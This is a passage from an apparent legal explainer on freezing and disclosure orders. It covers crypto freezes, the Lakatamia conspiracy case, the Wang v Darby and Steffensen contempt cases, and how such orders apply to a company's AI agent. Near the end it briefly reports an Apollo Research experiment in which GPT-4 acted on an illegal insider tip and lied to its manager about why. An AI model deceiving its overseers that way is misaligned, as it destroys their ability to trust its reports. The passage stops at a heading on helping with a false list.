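Acting quickly did not always contain the damage. Keyholders contained it in 38.0% of their cases and councils in 54.4%, though there were only nine council cases. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze an attacker's addresses within two hours, but the attacker still took 78.5% of the funds, using signed approvals that let another address move them.

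Even ether can sometimes be seized. After the theft of roughly $300 million from Kelp DAO in April 2026, the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, took control of $71 million of the stolen assets by temporarily changing the network's software. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the laundering picked up shortly afterwards, and that about $175 million went to two new wallets. Company R's ether is on Ethereum itself, which has no such council, and even on Arbitrum an ordinary creditor probably wouldn't get this kind of help.

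A fast freeze can also block the wrong people's assets. On 23 March 2026, Circle blocked 16 addresses under a sealed order in an American civil case. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) says they belonged to working businesses, such as casinos and payment processors, and that none was warned. One address was a shared contract through which thousands of people moved coins between two blockchains, so their USDC withdrawals stopped as well. AMLBot suspects that tracing software linked the contract to the businesses that used it and that nobody checked the link. Basu's *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze* (2026) reports that Circle had released five of the addresses by 28 March.

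Other people wait much longer for Tether to unfreeze their assets. Bitquery found that the 345 Ethereum addresses Tether had released were frozen for a median of 386 days, compared with 49 days on Tron. BlockSec gives a median of only 18.2 days, but it counted only addresses that Tether both froze and released in 2025, which excludes every wait of more than a year. Bitquery thinks Tether froze the released addresses by mistake, because almost none had ever been flagged as criminal. That is a reasonable inference, but Tether does not publish its reasons.

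Assets can also be lost while an issuer waits for a judge. Nine days after the 16 freezes, thieves took more than $280 million from Drift, a trading platform. The Block's *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction* reports an investigator's claim that Circle had six hours to act while the attacker moved over $230 million in USDC. Circle's chief executive defended the company's policy of waiting for the courts or the police. If an issuer froze coins on every private request, forged requests would become much more valuable.

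An issuer freeze is too late once the owner has emptied the address or swapped the coins for ether. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 7.3% of frozen Tether addresses and 18.7% of frozen USDC addresses on Ethereum were already empty when the freeze took effect.

### Applying sooner and following the coins

An applicant can save time by applying before the tracing is complete, telling the judge what is still uncertain and updating the evidence at the return hearing. The judge may then decide on weaker evidence, and if the tracing is wrong, the applicant may owe compensation under the undertaking in damages. Innocent people may also lose access to their money in the meantime. The risk is smaller for an ordinary freezing order, which does not depend on tracing particular coins.

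If Company R moves the ether to another of its own wallets after the order, the order still covers it because the company still owns it. But an exchange or issuer that received only the old address will not recognise the new one.

The applicant can ask for an order that covers listed wallets and any others the respondent uses, and then send exchanges an updated list as the coins move. An American judge may resist such broad wording. In *Blum*, the first order covered any other account or cryptocurrency wallet the defendants controlled. Ten days later the judge deleted that passage as "overly broad", although the injunction still barred the defendants from moving any assets they currently held. English judges routinely freeze all of a respondent's assets up to a maximum sum, so the same objection would carry less weight in a case against Company R.

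Applicants have more reason for caution when the list includes other people's wallets. Coins can pass through dozens of addresses in an hour, and some of the owners may have received them in honest sales. If an applicant's software adds each new address automatically, it could repeat the mistake that stopped thousands of strangers' withdrawals in March 2026. A person should check what each address is before the applicant notifies anyone, although the check gives an agent more time to move the coins.

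Following the coins stops working once they enter a mixer or an exchange's pooled wallet, because the next address may not be identifiable. A fraud victim who claims only those coins may then have nothing left to freeze, as in *Piroozzadeh*.

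## Orders that reach assets and people abroad

An English judge has no power over Company R's account in Singapore. The judge can still order Company R not to use it, because a freezing order is a command to the company. If the company disobeys, the judge can seize its assets in England.

It is harder to decide how a worldwide order should affect third parties. If the English rule against knowingly helping someone breach an order applied everywhere, an English judge could in effect instruct every bank in the world.

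### The Babanaft proviso

This problem arose in *Babanaft v Bassatne*, where a judge made a worldwide order in April 1988. Colton (2024), in *Lakatamia Shipping Company Ltd v Chang Tai-Chou & Ors*, quotes Nicholls LJ's account. The applicant's solicitors notified numerous overseas banks and strongly advised some of them to check with the solicitors before letting the respondents deal with their assets. A Swiss bank that paid its own customer in Switzerland might then have been in contempt of an English court. Nicholls LJ called this "an altogether exorbitant, extraterritorial jurisdiction".

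In another case, a judge tried to avoid the problem by making the applicant promise not to notify foreign third parties. Nicholls LJ thought this was not enough, because a bank might hear of the order in some other way. The Court of Appeal therefore put the limit in the order itself.

Paragraph 20 of the model order is the current version. Its general rule is that the order does not "affect or concern anyone outside the jurisdiction of this court". The jurisdiction is England and Wales, so even a bank that operates only in Scotland benefits. The order does affect the following people abroad:

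- The respondent, and any officer or agent of the respondent who holds a power of attorney. Without this exception, a company could get round the order by having someone sign for it in another country.
- Anyone who is subject to the English court's jurisdiction, has received written notice at their home or place of business in England and Wales, and is able to prevent a breach abroad. This is aimed mainly at international banks. Lord Donaldson had observed in *Derby v Weldon* that the ordinary contempt rule works well for a helper who is wholly inside or wholly outside England, but that banks operate across borders.
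- Anyone else, to the extent that a court in their own country declares the order enforceable or enforces it. Local judges then decide what local people must do.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Freezing Orders Practice Note (GPN-FRZG)* similarly says that an order covering foreign assets should protect third parties and people outside Australia.

### When a third party may follow foreign law

An international bank may still face conflicting duties. If it has received notice in London, paragraph 20 requires it to stop its Dubai branch from making a forbidden payment, but the customer could sue it there for refusing to pay. Lord Donaldson also asked whether it was fair to punish such a bank when its local competitors were free to follow the customer's instructions.

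Paragraph 21 covers this conflict only for assets outside England and Wales. It lets a third party do what it reasonably believes is required by the law of the country where the assets are, or by its contract with the respondent under the law governing that contract. A bank that relied on careful local legal advice should therefore be protected even if the advice was wrong. In *Bank of China v NBM* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that worldwide orders should ordinarily include this protection.

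A third party may also obey an order of the local court, provided the applicant's lawyers had reasonable notice of the application for it. Without this notice requirement, a respondent and a friendly bank could together obtain a local order that nobody opposed.

Paragraph 21 does not help the respondent. If Company R owes money to a supplier in Singapore, its duty under Singapore law does not excuse a breach of the order. To pay the supplier, the company needs to rely on the business exception, get the applicant's written agreement or ask the judge to vary the order.

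### The Monaco villas

In 2008 Nobu Su, a Taiwanese businessman, agreed to buy back freight derivatives from a company called Lakatamia but failed to do so. On 19 August 2011 an English judge made a worldwide freezing order against Su and various companies. In 2014 and 2015 Lakatamia won judgments for more than $47.6 million, and Su has not voluntarily paid any of it.

Su was the real owner of Cresta Overseas, a company that owned two villas in Monaco. When Cresta defaulted on its mortgages, Barclays asked a Monaco court to auction the villas. Cresta hired a Monaco lawyer, Arnaud Zabaldano. On 30 September 2015, Lakatamia's lawyer in Monaco sent Zabaldano a copy of a letter to Barclays' lawyer. The letter enclosed the freezing order and drew attention to its penal notice.

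Barclays refused to let a third party pay off Cresta's loans, partly because it did not want to take part in a possible fraud on Lakatamia, but Zabaldano replied that the English decision had no force in Monaco and did not concern Cresta. On 20 October Lakatamia applied to intervene in the auction case. The Monaco court rejected the application the next day because nobody had translated the supporting documents into French.

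The villas sold that day for €65.1 million. In February 2017, after Barclays had received its share, about €27.1 million reached Zabaldano's client account. On 21 February Cresta's director, Chang Tai-Chou, acting on Su's instructions, told Zabaldano to send nearly all of it to UP Shipping, a company that belonged to Su's mother. Two days later Zabaldano ordered the transfer of about $26.7 million. UP Shipping quickly paid the money to others. Monaco's courts did not recognise the English judgments until 6 July, more than four months after the transfer.

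In 2019 a judge sent Su to prison for 21 months for contempt. Lakatamia then sued Su, Chang and Zabaldano for damages.

### The trial in 2024

Zabaldano argued that the English court had no jurisdiction over him, lost, and took no further part in the case. At the trial, Colton, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, found that Zabaldano had known about the order, the unpaid debt and Su's ownership of Cresta. Zabaldano therefore knew that the transfer would put Su in breach.

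But Colton also found that Zabaldano honestly believed he was entitled, and even obliged, to follow his client's instructions. No Monaco court had yet recognised the English decisions, and Lakatamia had done nothing in Monaco to restrain him since 2015, though it knew he was acting for Cresta. Colton thought it would have been "exceptionally foolish" for a senior lawyer with a clean record to pay out the money unless he believed he could.

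After the hearing, Colton himself raised the question of whether the Babanaft proviso protected Zabaldano, and he decided that it did. The proviso does not mention contempt and is not limited to it, and he thought people would be misled if they could be liable for helping to breach an order that by its terms did not concern them. He also reasoned that the threat of $26 million in damages would control a foreigner's conduct much as a threat of punishment would. He would have decided differently if Zabaldano had done something independently wrongful, such as forging documents.

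Colton dismissed the claim against Chang because he was not satisfied that Chang knew about the order or the debt. The conspiracy claim against Su then failed too, because there was no proven co-conspirator.

### Why the proviso bars contempt but not conspiracy

On 5 November 2025, in *Lakatamia Shipping Co Ltd v Nobu Su/Hsin Chi Su*, the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and gave judgment against all three men. Males (2025), with whom the other two judges agreed, thought it "beggars belief" that Chang did not know about the order and the debt. If Chang did not know, he must have deliberately avoided finding out, which would be enough to make him liable.

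Males LJ held that the Supreme Court had already settled the point about the proviso in *JSC BTA Bank v Ablyazov* (2018). The case was a later stage of the bank's litigation against Mukhtar Ablyazov, whose loan agreements had led to the 2015 decision on the control test. The bank also sued Ilyas Khrapunov, who was in Switzerland. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the bank alleged that he had helped Ablyazov deal with assets held by foreign companies and conceal what became of them.

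The bank's claim was for conspiracy by unlawful means, a civil wrong for which the victim can recover damages. The claimant must prove that two or more people combined, that they intended to injure the claimant, that at least one of them used unlawful means as part of the plan, and that this caused a loss. Injuring the claimant need not be their main purpose. It can be enough that they knew their actions were bound to cause the injury.

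The Supreme Court held that breaching a freezing order can count as unlawful means in a conspiracy claim. In a contempt application against Khrapunov, the court would have to decide whether he had himself interfered with justice, and the proviso could protect him. In the conspiracy claim, the unlawful act was Ablyazov's breach of his own duty under the order. The proviso did not protect Ablyazov, so his breach was still unlawful, and Khrapunov could be liable for joining in.

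Males LJ applied the same reasoning to Zabaldano. Even if Zabaldano's transfer was lawful in Monaco, Su was breaching the order, and only one conspirator has to act unlawfully. Conspiracy is also easier to prove than contempt, because the applicant only has to show that the allegations are more likely than not to be true.

Colton had a reasonable point about coercion, because a lawyer who may have to pay $26 million will probably obey the order. Sales LJ had answered it in the Court of Appeal in *Ablyazov*. He accepted that it might be wrong to punish a foreigner protected by the proviso, but saw no reason why someone who deliberately helped to defeat a claimant's rights should not pay compensation. An honest foreign bank that makes a mistake is unlikely to be liable, because conspiracy requires knowledge and intention.

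Erskine Chambers' *JSC BTA BANK V ABLYAZOV [2018] UKSC 19* says the Supreme Court also suggested that courts might one day award damages for contempt itself. Such damages would help applicants less against people abroad, because anyone the proviso protects from contempt would presumably not have to pay them.

#### Honest belief

Zabaldano's honest belief was no defence to the conspiracy claim. In *Racing Partnership v Done Bros* (2020), the Court of Appeal had held by a majority that a conspirator must know the facts that make the conduct unlawful, but need not know that it is unlawful. Zabaldano knew those facts, so Males LJ did not have to decide whether Colton was right to accept that the belief was genuine.

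Lakatamia had also sued Zabaldano for inducing a violation of its rights under the English judgments, a new kind of claim called the Marex tort. Colton held that a defendant's honest belief defeats this claim because it means he lacks the necessary intention. He added that Zabaldano's duty to his client would in any case have justified what he did. The Court of Appeal left both points open, though Males LJ doubted that Zabaldano could necessarily have proved that justification, because he could have asked the English court for directions before making the transfer.

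*Lakatamia* gives limited guidance on conflicting foreign duties because nobody pleaded Monaco law at the trial, and Colton therefore applied English law to the claims. A defendant who took part in the trial and proved that local law required the transfer would have a better argument than Zabaldano did.

In October 2024 a Monaco court declared, in a default judgment, that Zabaldano was not at fault and that the English ruling on jurisdiction had no effect in Monaco. Monaco's bar association told the Court of Appeal about this decision, which was under appeal, and said it was concerned that Monaco lawyers had to follow their own professional rules. Males LJ said none of this could affect the result. Lakatamia may still find it difficult to collect damages from Zabaldano in Monaco.

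#### The application to the Supreme Court

Su has applied to the UK Supreme Court for permission to appeal. The court's case page, *Lakatamia Shipping Company Limited and others (Respondents) v Nobu Su*, lists the application as UKSC/2026/0019, issued on 18 February 2026. The issue is whether the Court of Appeal was right to overturn Colton's findings of fact and his reasons for distinguishing *Ablyazov*. The page recorded no decision on permission at the start of August 2026, and the case is not in the UK Supreme Court's list for June or the July list in its *Permission to Appeal* (2026). The Court of Appeal's decision stands unless the Supreme Court takes the case and changes the law.

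### Does the wording mislead foreign readers?

Mishcon de Reya, which acted for Zabaldano, argues that the model order now misleads the people it is supposed to protect. A foreign bank reads that the order does not "affect or concern" it, but may have to pay millions in damages for helping the respondent. An English deputy judge misunderstood the proviso, so a foreign bank can hardly be expected to understand it. The firm wants the model order to state that the proviso limits only contempt proceedings. Until then, it advises applicants' lawyers to explain the risk of a civil claim when they send the order abroad, but admits that some will explain it better than others.

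Under the judgments, people are liable only if they know what the respondent must not do and deliberately help the respondent do it. Anyone with notice of the order who is unsure of their position can also ask the court to vary it under paragraph 16.

This reply justifies the liability well, but it doesn't justify the wording. A lawyer in Monaco who reads that an order does not concern him has little reason to ask an English judge about it. The Ministry of Justice kept the phrase in the 2025 model, seven years after *Ablyazov*, without adding a footnote. Adding a sentence about civil claims would not reduce anyone's liability, and it might deter some people from helping.

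### Orders against people abroad

An applicant who also wants an order against the foreign helper normally needs the English court's permission to serve the application abroad, and must show that the application falls within one of the categories in the court's rules, which lawyers call gateways. This requirement defeated the applicants in *Gilbert*, although Quest found they had a good case in principle for freezing the two recipients' assets.

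Forsters' *Beyond reach* explains why the main gateways did not apply. The gateway for injunctions covers only final ones. Another covers a "necessary or proper party" to an existing claim, but the court had already tried the claim against the finance company. The gateway for enforcing judgments was unavailable because a freezing order only preserves assets for later enforcement. The gateway for claims under legislation was also unavailable, because the statute that lets judges grant injunctions does not itself create a right to bring proceedings. Forsters understand that the decision is under appeal and suggest applicants seek such orders at the start of a lawsuit, when the "proper party" gateway may still be available.

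In *Lakatamia*, by contrast, an earlier judge had allowed the conspiracy claim through a gateway because Lakatamia suffered its loss in England. An applicant may therefore find it easier to sue a foreign helper for damages after the money is gone than to stop the helper beforehand.

The other way to stop a foreign third party is to apply to a court in its own country, but the applicant needs the English court's permission to do so. Chambers and Partners' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* explains that this requirement protects the respondent from having to fight a separate case in every country where they have assets. According to Charles Russell Speechlys, the English court considers whether the benefit to the applicant is proportionate to the cost. Lakatamia's failure in Monaco shows that applicants also need to prepare for the foreign court's requirements, including translations.

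### The United States

American federal courts usually won't grant a freezing order before judgment to an applicant with an ordinary debt claim. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), investors had bought about $75 million of unsecured notes from a Mexican company that later ran into financial trouble. They feared the company would use its remaining assets to pay other creditors, and a trial judge ordered it not to transfer those assets.

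The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the judge had no power to do this. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that federal judges have the powers that the English Court of Chancery had in 1789. That court did not freeze a debtor's assets for a creditor who had not yet won a judgment. English judges took much the same view until 1975, and Scalia thought that Congress should decide whether to make such a large change. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that judges should be able to adapt their remedies, partly because technology let debtors send assets abroad almost instantly. Her argument is stronger now that software can decide to make the transfer as well as carry it out.

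Despite *Grupo Mexicano*, an American federal judge can still protect particular assets that a claimant says are theirs, as in the cases brought by Blum and Cohn. *Grupo Mexicano* does not apply once the creditor has a judgment, and before judgment federal courts can use state procedures to attach a debtor's property. If Company R owed an ordinary debt and kept money with a bank that operated only in America, the English order would bind the company but not the bank. The applicant would probably need an attachment under state law to stop the bank from paying out the money.

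### Company R's Singapore account

Suppose the ether has halved in value, so that Company R may use just under £50,000 of its foreign assets. Its agent nevertheless tells the Singapore bank to pay £150,000 to an outsider, and no exception applies. The payment would breach the order in the same way as a forbidden payment from London. The bank's position depends on where it operates and what notice it has received:

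- **The bank operates only in Singapore.** Paragraph 20 protects it from contempt, even if the applicant has emailed it a copy of the order. The bank can follow the agent's instruction unless a Singapore court says otherwise.
- **The bank has a London branch, but the applicant notifies only the head office in Singapore.** The order still does not affect the bank's conduct in Singapore, because paragraph 20 requires written notice at a place of business in England and Wales.
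- **The applicant delivers written notice to the London branch.** The order now affects the bank if it is able to stop the payment. Paragraph 21 still lets it pay if it reasonably believes that Singapore law or its contract requires this. If the contract lets the bank refuse a payment because of a foreign court order, such a belief would be hard to defend.
- **A Singapore judge freezes the account.** The bank must obey that judge, whatever paragraphs 20 and 21 allow.

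In the first three cases, the applicant could also try to sue the bank for conspiracy, but would usually struggle to prove that the bank had the necessary knowledge. Zabaldano knew that the transfer would breach the order, whereas the Singapore bank sees only one account and may not know what the ether is worth or how much money the company has in London. The bank would be at greater risk if the applicant sent it those figures and it then knowingly helped the company empty the account.

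No court appears to have decided whether paragraph 21 is a defence to conspiracy. On the reasoning in *Lakatamia*, Company R's breach is still unlawful even if the bank is free to pay. But a bank that had to pay under Singapore law could argue that it was only performing its contract and had not joined any plan to injure the applicant. If the bank has time, its safest course is to hold the payment, as far as local law allows, while it asks the applicant's lawyers or the English court for directions.

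### An agent spread over four countries

Company R's agent may depend on people and equipment in several countries. Suppose they are arranged as follows:

| | Location | Effect of paragraph 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Company R, the principal | England | The order binds it wherever its assets are |
| The agent's host | An Irish company with an office in London | The order affects the host if it receives written notice in London and can stop the transfer |
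| The model provider | A Californian company with no office in England | The order does not affect it unless a local court enforces the order |
| The wallet key | Secure hardware in Germany | None, because a key is not a person |

Paragraph 20 depends on where people are and where they receive notice, so the country where the software runs makes no difference. Moving the agent to a server in another country would not release Company R from the order. But if the new host had no connection with England, the applicant could no longer threaten it with contempt proceedings.

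The exception for an "agent" with a power of attorney does not cover the AI agent, which cannot hold one. It would cover an employee in Dublin who had a power of attorney from Company R and supervised the software. The applicant should also check which company is the host, because a large technology business may have an English subsidiary, and a letter to the subsidiary's office might not count as notice at the host's own place of business.

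The host could not use paragraph 21 to justify helping with a transfer if a court decided that the ether was in England. If the ether was abroad, the host could cite a duty under its contract, perhaps governed by Irish law, to keep the agent running. But many hosting contracts let the provider suspend a customer for legal reasons, and a host with that right could not easily claim that it had to continue.

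The key's location matters only indirectly. A judge might consider it when deciding where the ether is, and whoever controls the hardware may be able to prevent a transfer. If a German company with no presence in England controls the hardware, the applicant would need a German court's help to make it act.

The model provider and the data centre are unlikely to be liable for conspiracy, because they will rarely know about a particular transfer. Company R cannot conspire with its own AI agent, because a conspiracy needs at least two legal persons. If a director tells the agent to send the ether away and nobody outside the company helps, the applicant may be able to sue the director and the company as conspirators, but has no foreign intermediary like Zabaldano to sue.

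## Asset disclosure orders and help with hiding assets

An applicant can notify only the banks it knows the respondent uses. If the applicant knows about Company R's London account but not about the Singapore account or the ether, the order still binds the company, but no outsider knows to stop the agent from spending the other £500,000. The applicant might never find out that it was spent. An applicant who does not know what the company owned at the start also cannot tell whether the company's assets have fallen below the maximum sum.

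English judges usually combine a freezing order with a disclosure order. Keyser (2024), in *Wang v Darby*, called disclosure "a critical element" in making a freezing order effective. Disclosure also has to come early. Mellor (2026), in *DBLP Sea Cow Limited v Lars Steffensen*, quoted another judge's warning that tracing gets harder the longer the claimant has to wait, because more of the assets will have gone.

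### The list and the affidavit

Paragraph 11 of the model order requires the respondent to tell the applicant's lawyers about their assets "to the best of their ability". The respondent must give the value, location and details of each asset, including any debts secured on it, and must include assets that are jointly owned or in someone else's name. The control test in paragraph 7 applies to the whole order, so if a friend holds a wallet and sends coins wherever Company R directs, the company should list those coins.

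The judge sets the deadline. The Ministry of Justice warns applicants to propose a realistic one, because they may have to pay costs if the respondent has to go back to court for more time.

The judge can also set a minimum value below which the respondent need not list an asset. The minimum was £5,000 in *Wang* and £1,000 in *Steffensen*. In the model order, the minimum applies to an asset's value before deducting any debts secured on it, whereas those debts are deducted when calculating the maximum sum. Suppose the minimum is £10,000 and Company R has pledged its £300,000 of ether for a loan of £295,000. The ether adds only £5,000 to the company's total, but the company must still list it and describe the loan. The company also could not sensibly leave out the ether on the ground that its agent had spread it over 100 wallets of £3,000 each.

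Paragraph 12 requires the respondent to repeat the information in an affidavit, a sworn written statement. An AI agent cannot swear one, so a director would have to do it for Company R. In *Varma v Atkinson*, as Mellor explains, a court ordered a company to provide an affidavit of its assets, and nobody provided one. The company's sole director was in contempt because he knew about the order, knew he was the only director and knew there was no affidavit. A director who leaves the task to an agent and never checks whether the affidavit was sent is in a similar position.

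Under paragraph 13, a respondent may be entitled to withhold information that is likely to incriminate them. The paragraph recommends taking legal advice before refusing, because a wrongful refusal is contempt of court. A company can claim this privilege against self-incrimination for itself but not to protect its directors. In many fraud cases about property, the Fraud Act 2006 removes the privilege, but prosecutors then cannot use the answers to prove fraud offences against the person who gave them.

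### *Wang v Darby*

Zi Wang and Graham Darby, both cryptocurrency traders, swapped bitcoin for Tezos, another cryptocurrency, in deals made in December 2018 and January 2019. Wang said that Darby never returned his 400,000 Tezos. On 2 August 2021 a judge froze Darby's assets up to £1,000,000 and gave him five working days to list those worth more than £5,000. The order expressly required him to list all his cryptocurrency and state "precisely" where it was.

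Darby's solicitors sent a list of his assets that included no cryptocurrency. They said he had sold practically all of his cryptocurrency by January 2021 and might have "negligible" amounts left. They also said he had saved his wallet details on an encrypted hard drive and had forgotten the password because of memory problems. Darby then confirmed in a witness statement that the solicitors' letter was true.

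Wang's expert, Richard Sanders of the investigation firm CipherBlade, had already linked at least 100 bitcoin to Darby from public blockchain records. Darby's own disclosure strengthened that link, because it included records from the exchange Coinbase of withdrawals that led to five of the wallets Sanders had identified. Someone with working credentials had also moved about 55 bitcoin between these wallets on 30 April 2021, three months after Darby had supposedly sold nearly everything.

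Wang brought three charges of contempt:

- Darby left the 100 bitcoin out of the disclosure letter.
- He left them out of the witness statement.
- He knowingly made a false statement when he confirmed the letter, including its account of the forgotten password.

On 10 June 2024 Keyser found all three proved beyond reasonable doubt. Sanders's evidence was strong, but it was untested because Darby never produced an expert of his own and did not attend the hearing. Darby later accepted that he was in contempt.

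The coins were worth about $4 million when Darby left them off the list, roughly twice what he was later ordered to pay Wang. On 24 July 2024 the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, 12 of which the court might set aside if he complied. He eventually complied and apologised, and the two men settled. In February 2025 the Court of Appeal cut the sentence to the time he had served. *Darby v Wang* (Dingemans, 2025) gives this as 146 days, equivalent to a sentence of 292 days.

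Company R would still own the ether if it lost the key, so it could not leave the ether off its list. It should list the wallet and explain why it cannot open it.

### The committal of Lars Steffensen

In May 2025 Lars Steffensen agreed to buy 2.5 million shares in Rezolve, an AI company, from DBLP Sea Cow. He had to hold them on trust for DBLP until he paid. He never paid, and by September he had sold them all, using a sham, backdated version of the contract to satisfy his broker.

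DBLP obtained a proprietary injunction rather than an ordinary freezing order because it claimed to own the shares and whatever Steffensen had received for them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, four judges ordered him to reveal where the money had gone. He said that about £3.1 million had gone to creditors of a company he owned, but refused to name them or give his bank details. He claimed that DBLP's owner would harass the creditors and disrupt his banking relationships. After Mellor rejected this excuse in October, Steffensen repeated it in his next affidavit. He served no affidavit in response to the last two orders.

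DBLP won a judgment for $7,125,000 but had recovered only £119 by the time of the contempt hearing in July 2026. Steffensen did not attend. Mellor J found him in contempt of all four orders and concluded that he had deliberately tried to prevent DBLP from tracing the money. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of two years, half of which Steffensen would serve before release, and ordered him to pay £85,000 in costs. His whereabouts were unknown, so the sentence was to start when he surrendered or was arrested.

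Mellor J refused to suspend the sentence or to set aside part of it as an incentive to comply. So much time had passed that the information might no longer help DBLP recover anything. Darby's late disclosure was more useful because he still had the bitcoin.

The sentencing principles in *Steffensen* came largely from freezing order cases. A deliberate and substantial breach of a disclosure order normally leads to immediate imprisonment for months rather than weeks. St John's Buildings' *12 month prison sentence for failing to provide asset information* (2025) describes a case in which a judge imposed 12 months on a respondent who had ignored a freezing order's requirement to list her assets. A respondent with a genuine fear about how an applicant will use the information should ask the court, before the deadline passes, to restrict who sees it.

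### Orders that make third parties reveal information

If the respondent refuses to list their assets, or the applicant doubts that the list is complete, a court can sometimes order someone else to provide the information.

A *Norwich Pharmacal* order takes its name from a 1973 decision of the House of Lords. A patent owner knew that others were importing its chemical without permission, but only the customs authority knew their names. The House of Lords held that anyone who becomes mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to give the victim the information needed to pursue the wrongdoer. A bystander ordinarily has no such duty. The applicant must show an arguable wrong and a real need for the information.

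A *Bankers Trust* order helps a victim find property they claim to own. In the 1980 case that gave the order its name, two men had used forged cheques to obtain $1 million from a New York bank, and much of the money had gone to a bank in London. The Court of Appeal ordered the London bank to reveal its records despite its duty of confidentiality to its customers. An applicant needs strong evidence of ownership and a real prospect that the information will help find or preserve the property. An ordinary creditor of Company R claims no particular coins, so they would normally have to rely on *Norwich Pharmacal*.

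#### An AI provider's records

Suppose Company R's agent, running on a host's servers, sent the ether to an outsider in breach of the order. The host was mixed up in the breach even if nobody there knew about it. The applicant would have a good argument for making the host reveal when the transfer took place, where the coins went and which account the instruction came from.

The applicant would find it harder to obtain every prompt and log. These might show when the agent processed the order and whether a director told it to pay, both useful evidence of contempt. But they might also contain trade secrets, staff records and other customers' information. A judge would want the applicant to identify particular dates or transfers, and to explain why Company R could not provide the logs itself. Evidence that the company was about to delete them would be one good reason.

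A model developer may hold the text of prompts but no record of any payment, and a provider cannot disclose logs it never kept. Since 2022, English rules have made it easier to serve a provider abroad with an application for information about a wrongdoer's identity or the applicant's missing property. The provider may still ignore an English order, as Huobi did in *Wilden*. If the provider is American, the applicant could ask an American court to order it to give evidence for the English case, but the provider might object that a federal statute bars it from giving a customer's messages to a private litigant.

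Company R is often the simplest source, because parties to a lawsuit must keep and disclose relevant documents, and the English definition of a document includes logs. American lawyers take a similar view, and Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it for disclosure purposes, even though it is on someone else's server.

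American courts have also made a provider keep and produce logs. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, including logs users had asked it to delete. The district judge upheld the order although OpenAI said it would have to keep billions of conversations. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* says courts have since compelled the production of AI logs on a massive scale. However, OpenAI was a defendant in that case, accused of copyright infringement. A court would probably ask much less of a provider connected to the dispute only because Company R was its customer.

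### Whether conversations with AI systems are privileged

A respondent may claim that prompts are confidential because they concern legal advice or a lawsuit. The two main protections in American law are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Federal judges have disagreed about how the work product doctrine applies to conversations with AI systems.

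Bradley Heppner, a company executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection covered them. Privilege did not apply because Claude was not a lawyer and Heppner had accepted a privacy policy that allowed Anthropic to train on his conversations and disclose them to others. The reports were not work product because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The judge suggested that the answer might be different if they had.

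Other judges have given more protection, according to Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* and National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book*:

| Case | Court | Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | Federal court, Eastern District of Michigan | 10 February | A claimant could assert work product protection for material made with AI |
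| *United States v. Heppner* | Federal court, Southern District of New York | 10 February, reasons on 17 February | No protection for a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | Federal court, District of Colorado | 30 March | A claimant without a lawyer could assert work product protection |
| *Assini v. Hayward* | New York state trial court | 4 June | Adopted the reasoning in *Morgan* |
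| *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department* | Federal court, District of Nevada | 29 September | An expert's prompts were protected, but he had to hand over case summaries made by ChatGPT |

The judges disagree partly because the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by the party's lawyer, whereas *Heppner* was a criminal case. They also disagree about confidentiality. In *Morgan*, the judge held that sending text to an AI company does not by itself forfeit the protection, since nearly all electronic work now passes through someone else's systems. The material loses its protection if the user discloses it to an opponent or makes it much more likely that an opponent will get it. *Morgan* is more persuasive on this point, because it is hard to see why notes kept with many other online services would be confidential under Rakoff's reasoning.

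These decisions do not bind English judges. English law protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and some communications with other people made for the dominant purpose of a lawsuit. If Company R's solicitors told it to prepare a draft list with an AI system, the company would have a reasonable claim to keep the drafts private. It would have a much weaker claim for the agent's everyday payment logs.

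Even if the company's claim of privilege succeeds, it must still disclose that the wallet exists. Privilege can protect a conversation about the wallet, but English and American law do not protect a conversation whose purpose is to commit a fraud, even if it is with a lawyer. A court may therefore one day read a director's request for help in hiding the ether.

### Help with a truthful list

An AI system can help a respondent who wants to obey a disclosure order by searching bank statements, exchange accounts, company records and its own wallet keys to compile an inventory of assets. Company R's inventory should include less obvious assets, such as shares in subsidiaries, unpaid invoices and coins locked in a smart contract. If the order contains the optional words about legal and beneficial interests, the inventory should also include the coins that Company R holds on trust for customers.

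The system can also value the assets. The price of ether changes by the minute, so the list should include the time and source of each price. It should also mark estimates, such as the value of shares in a private company.

The person who swears the affidavit has to check all this, because an AI agent may miss an account or give a false explanation of its own dealings. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 acted on an illegal inside tip in a simulated trading firm and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The experiment is a poor guide to how a current model would respond to a director who asked it to hide a wallet, because nobody had asked GPT-4 to conceal anything and much newer models have since replaced it. A director can guard against mistakes and deception by comparing the agent's list with bank statements and the blockchain, much as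 Sanders did with Darby's list.

If an answer might incriminate the respondent, an AI system can explain the privilege against self-incrimination and help them prepare questions for a lawyer. The respondent should state that they are withholding information, so that a judge can decide whether they are entitled to. The AI system should not leave the asset off the disclosure without saying so.

If the deadline is too short or the order is too wide, the system can draft an application to vary the order. Paragraph 16 requires the respondent to give the applicant's lawyers the substance of any evidence in writing beforehand. The original deadline still applies unless the judge extends it or the applicant agrees in writing to extend it, so the respondent should provide what they can in the meantime.

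### Help with a false one

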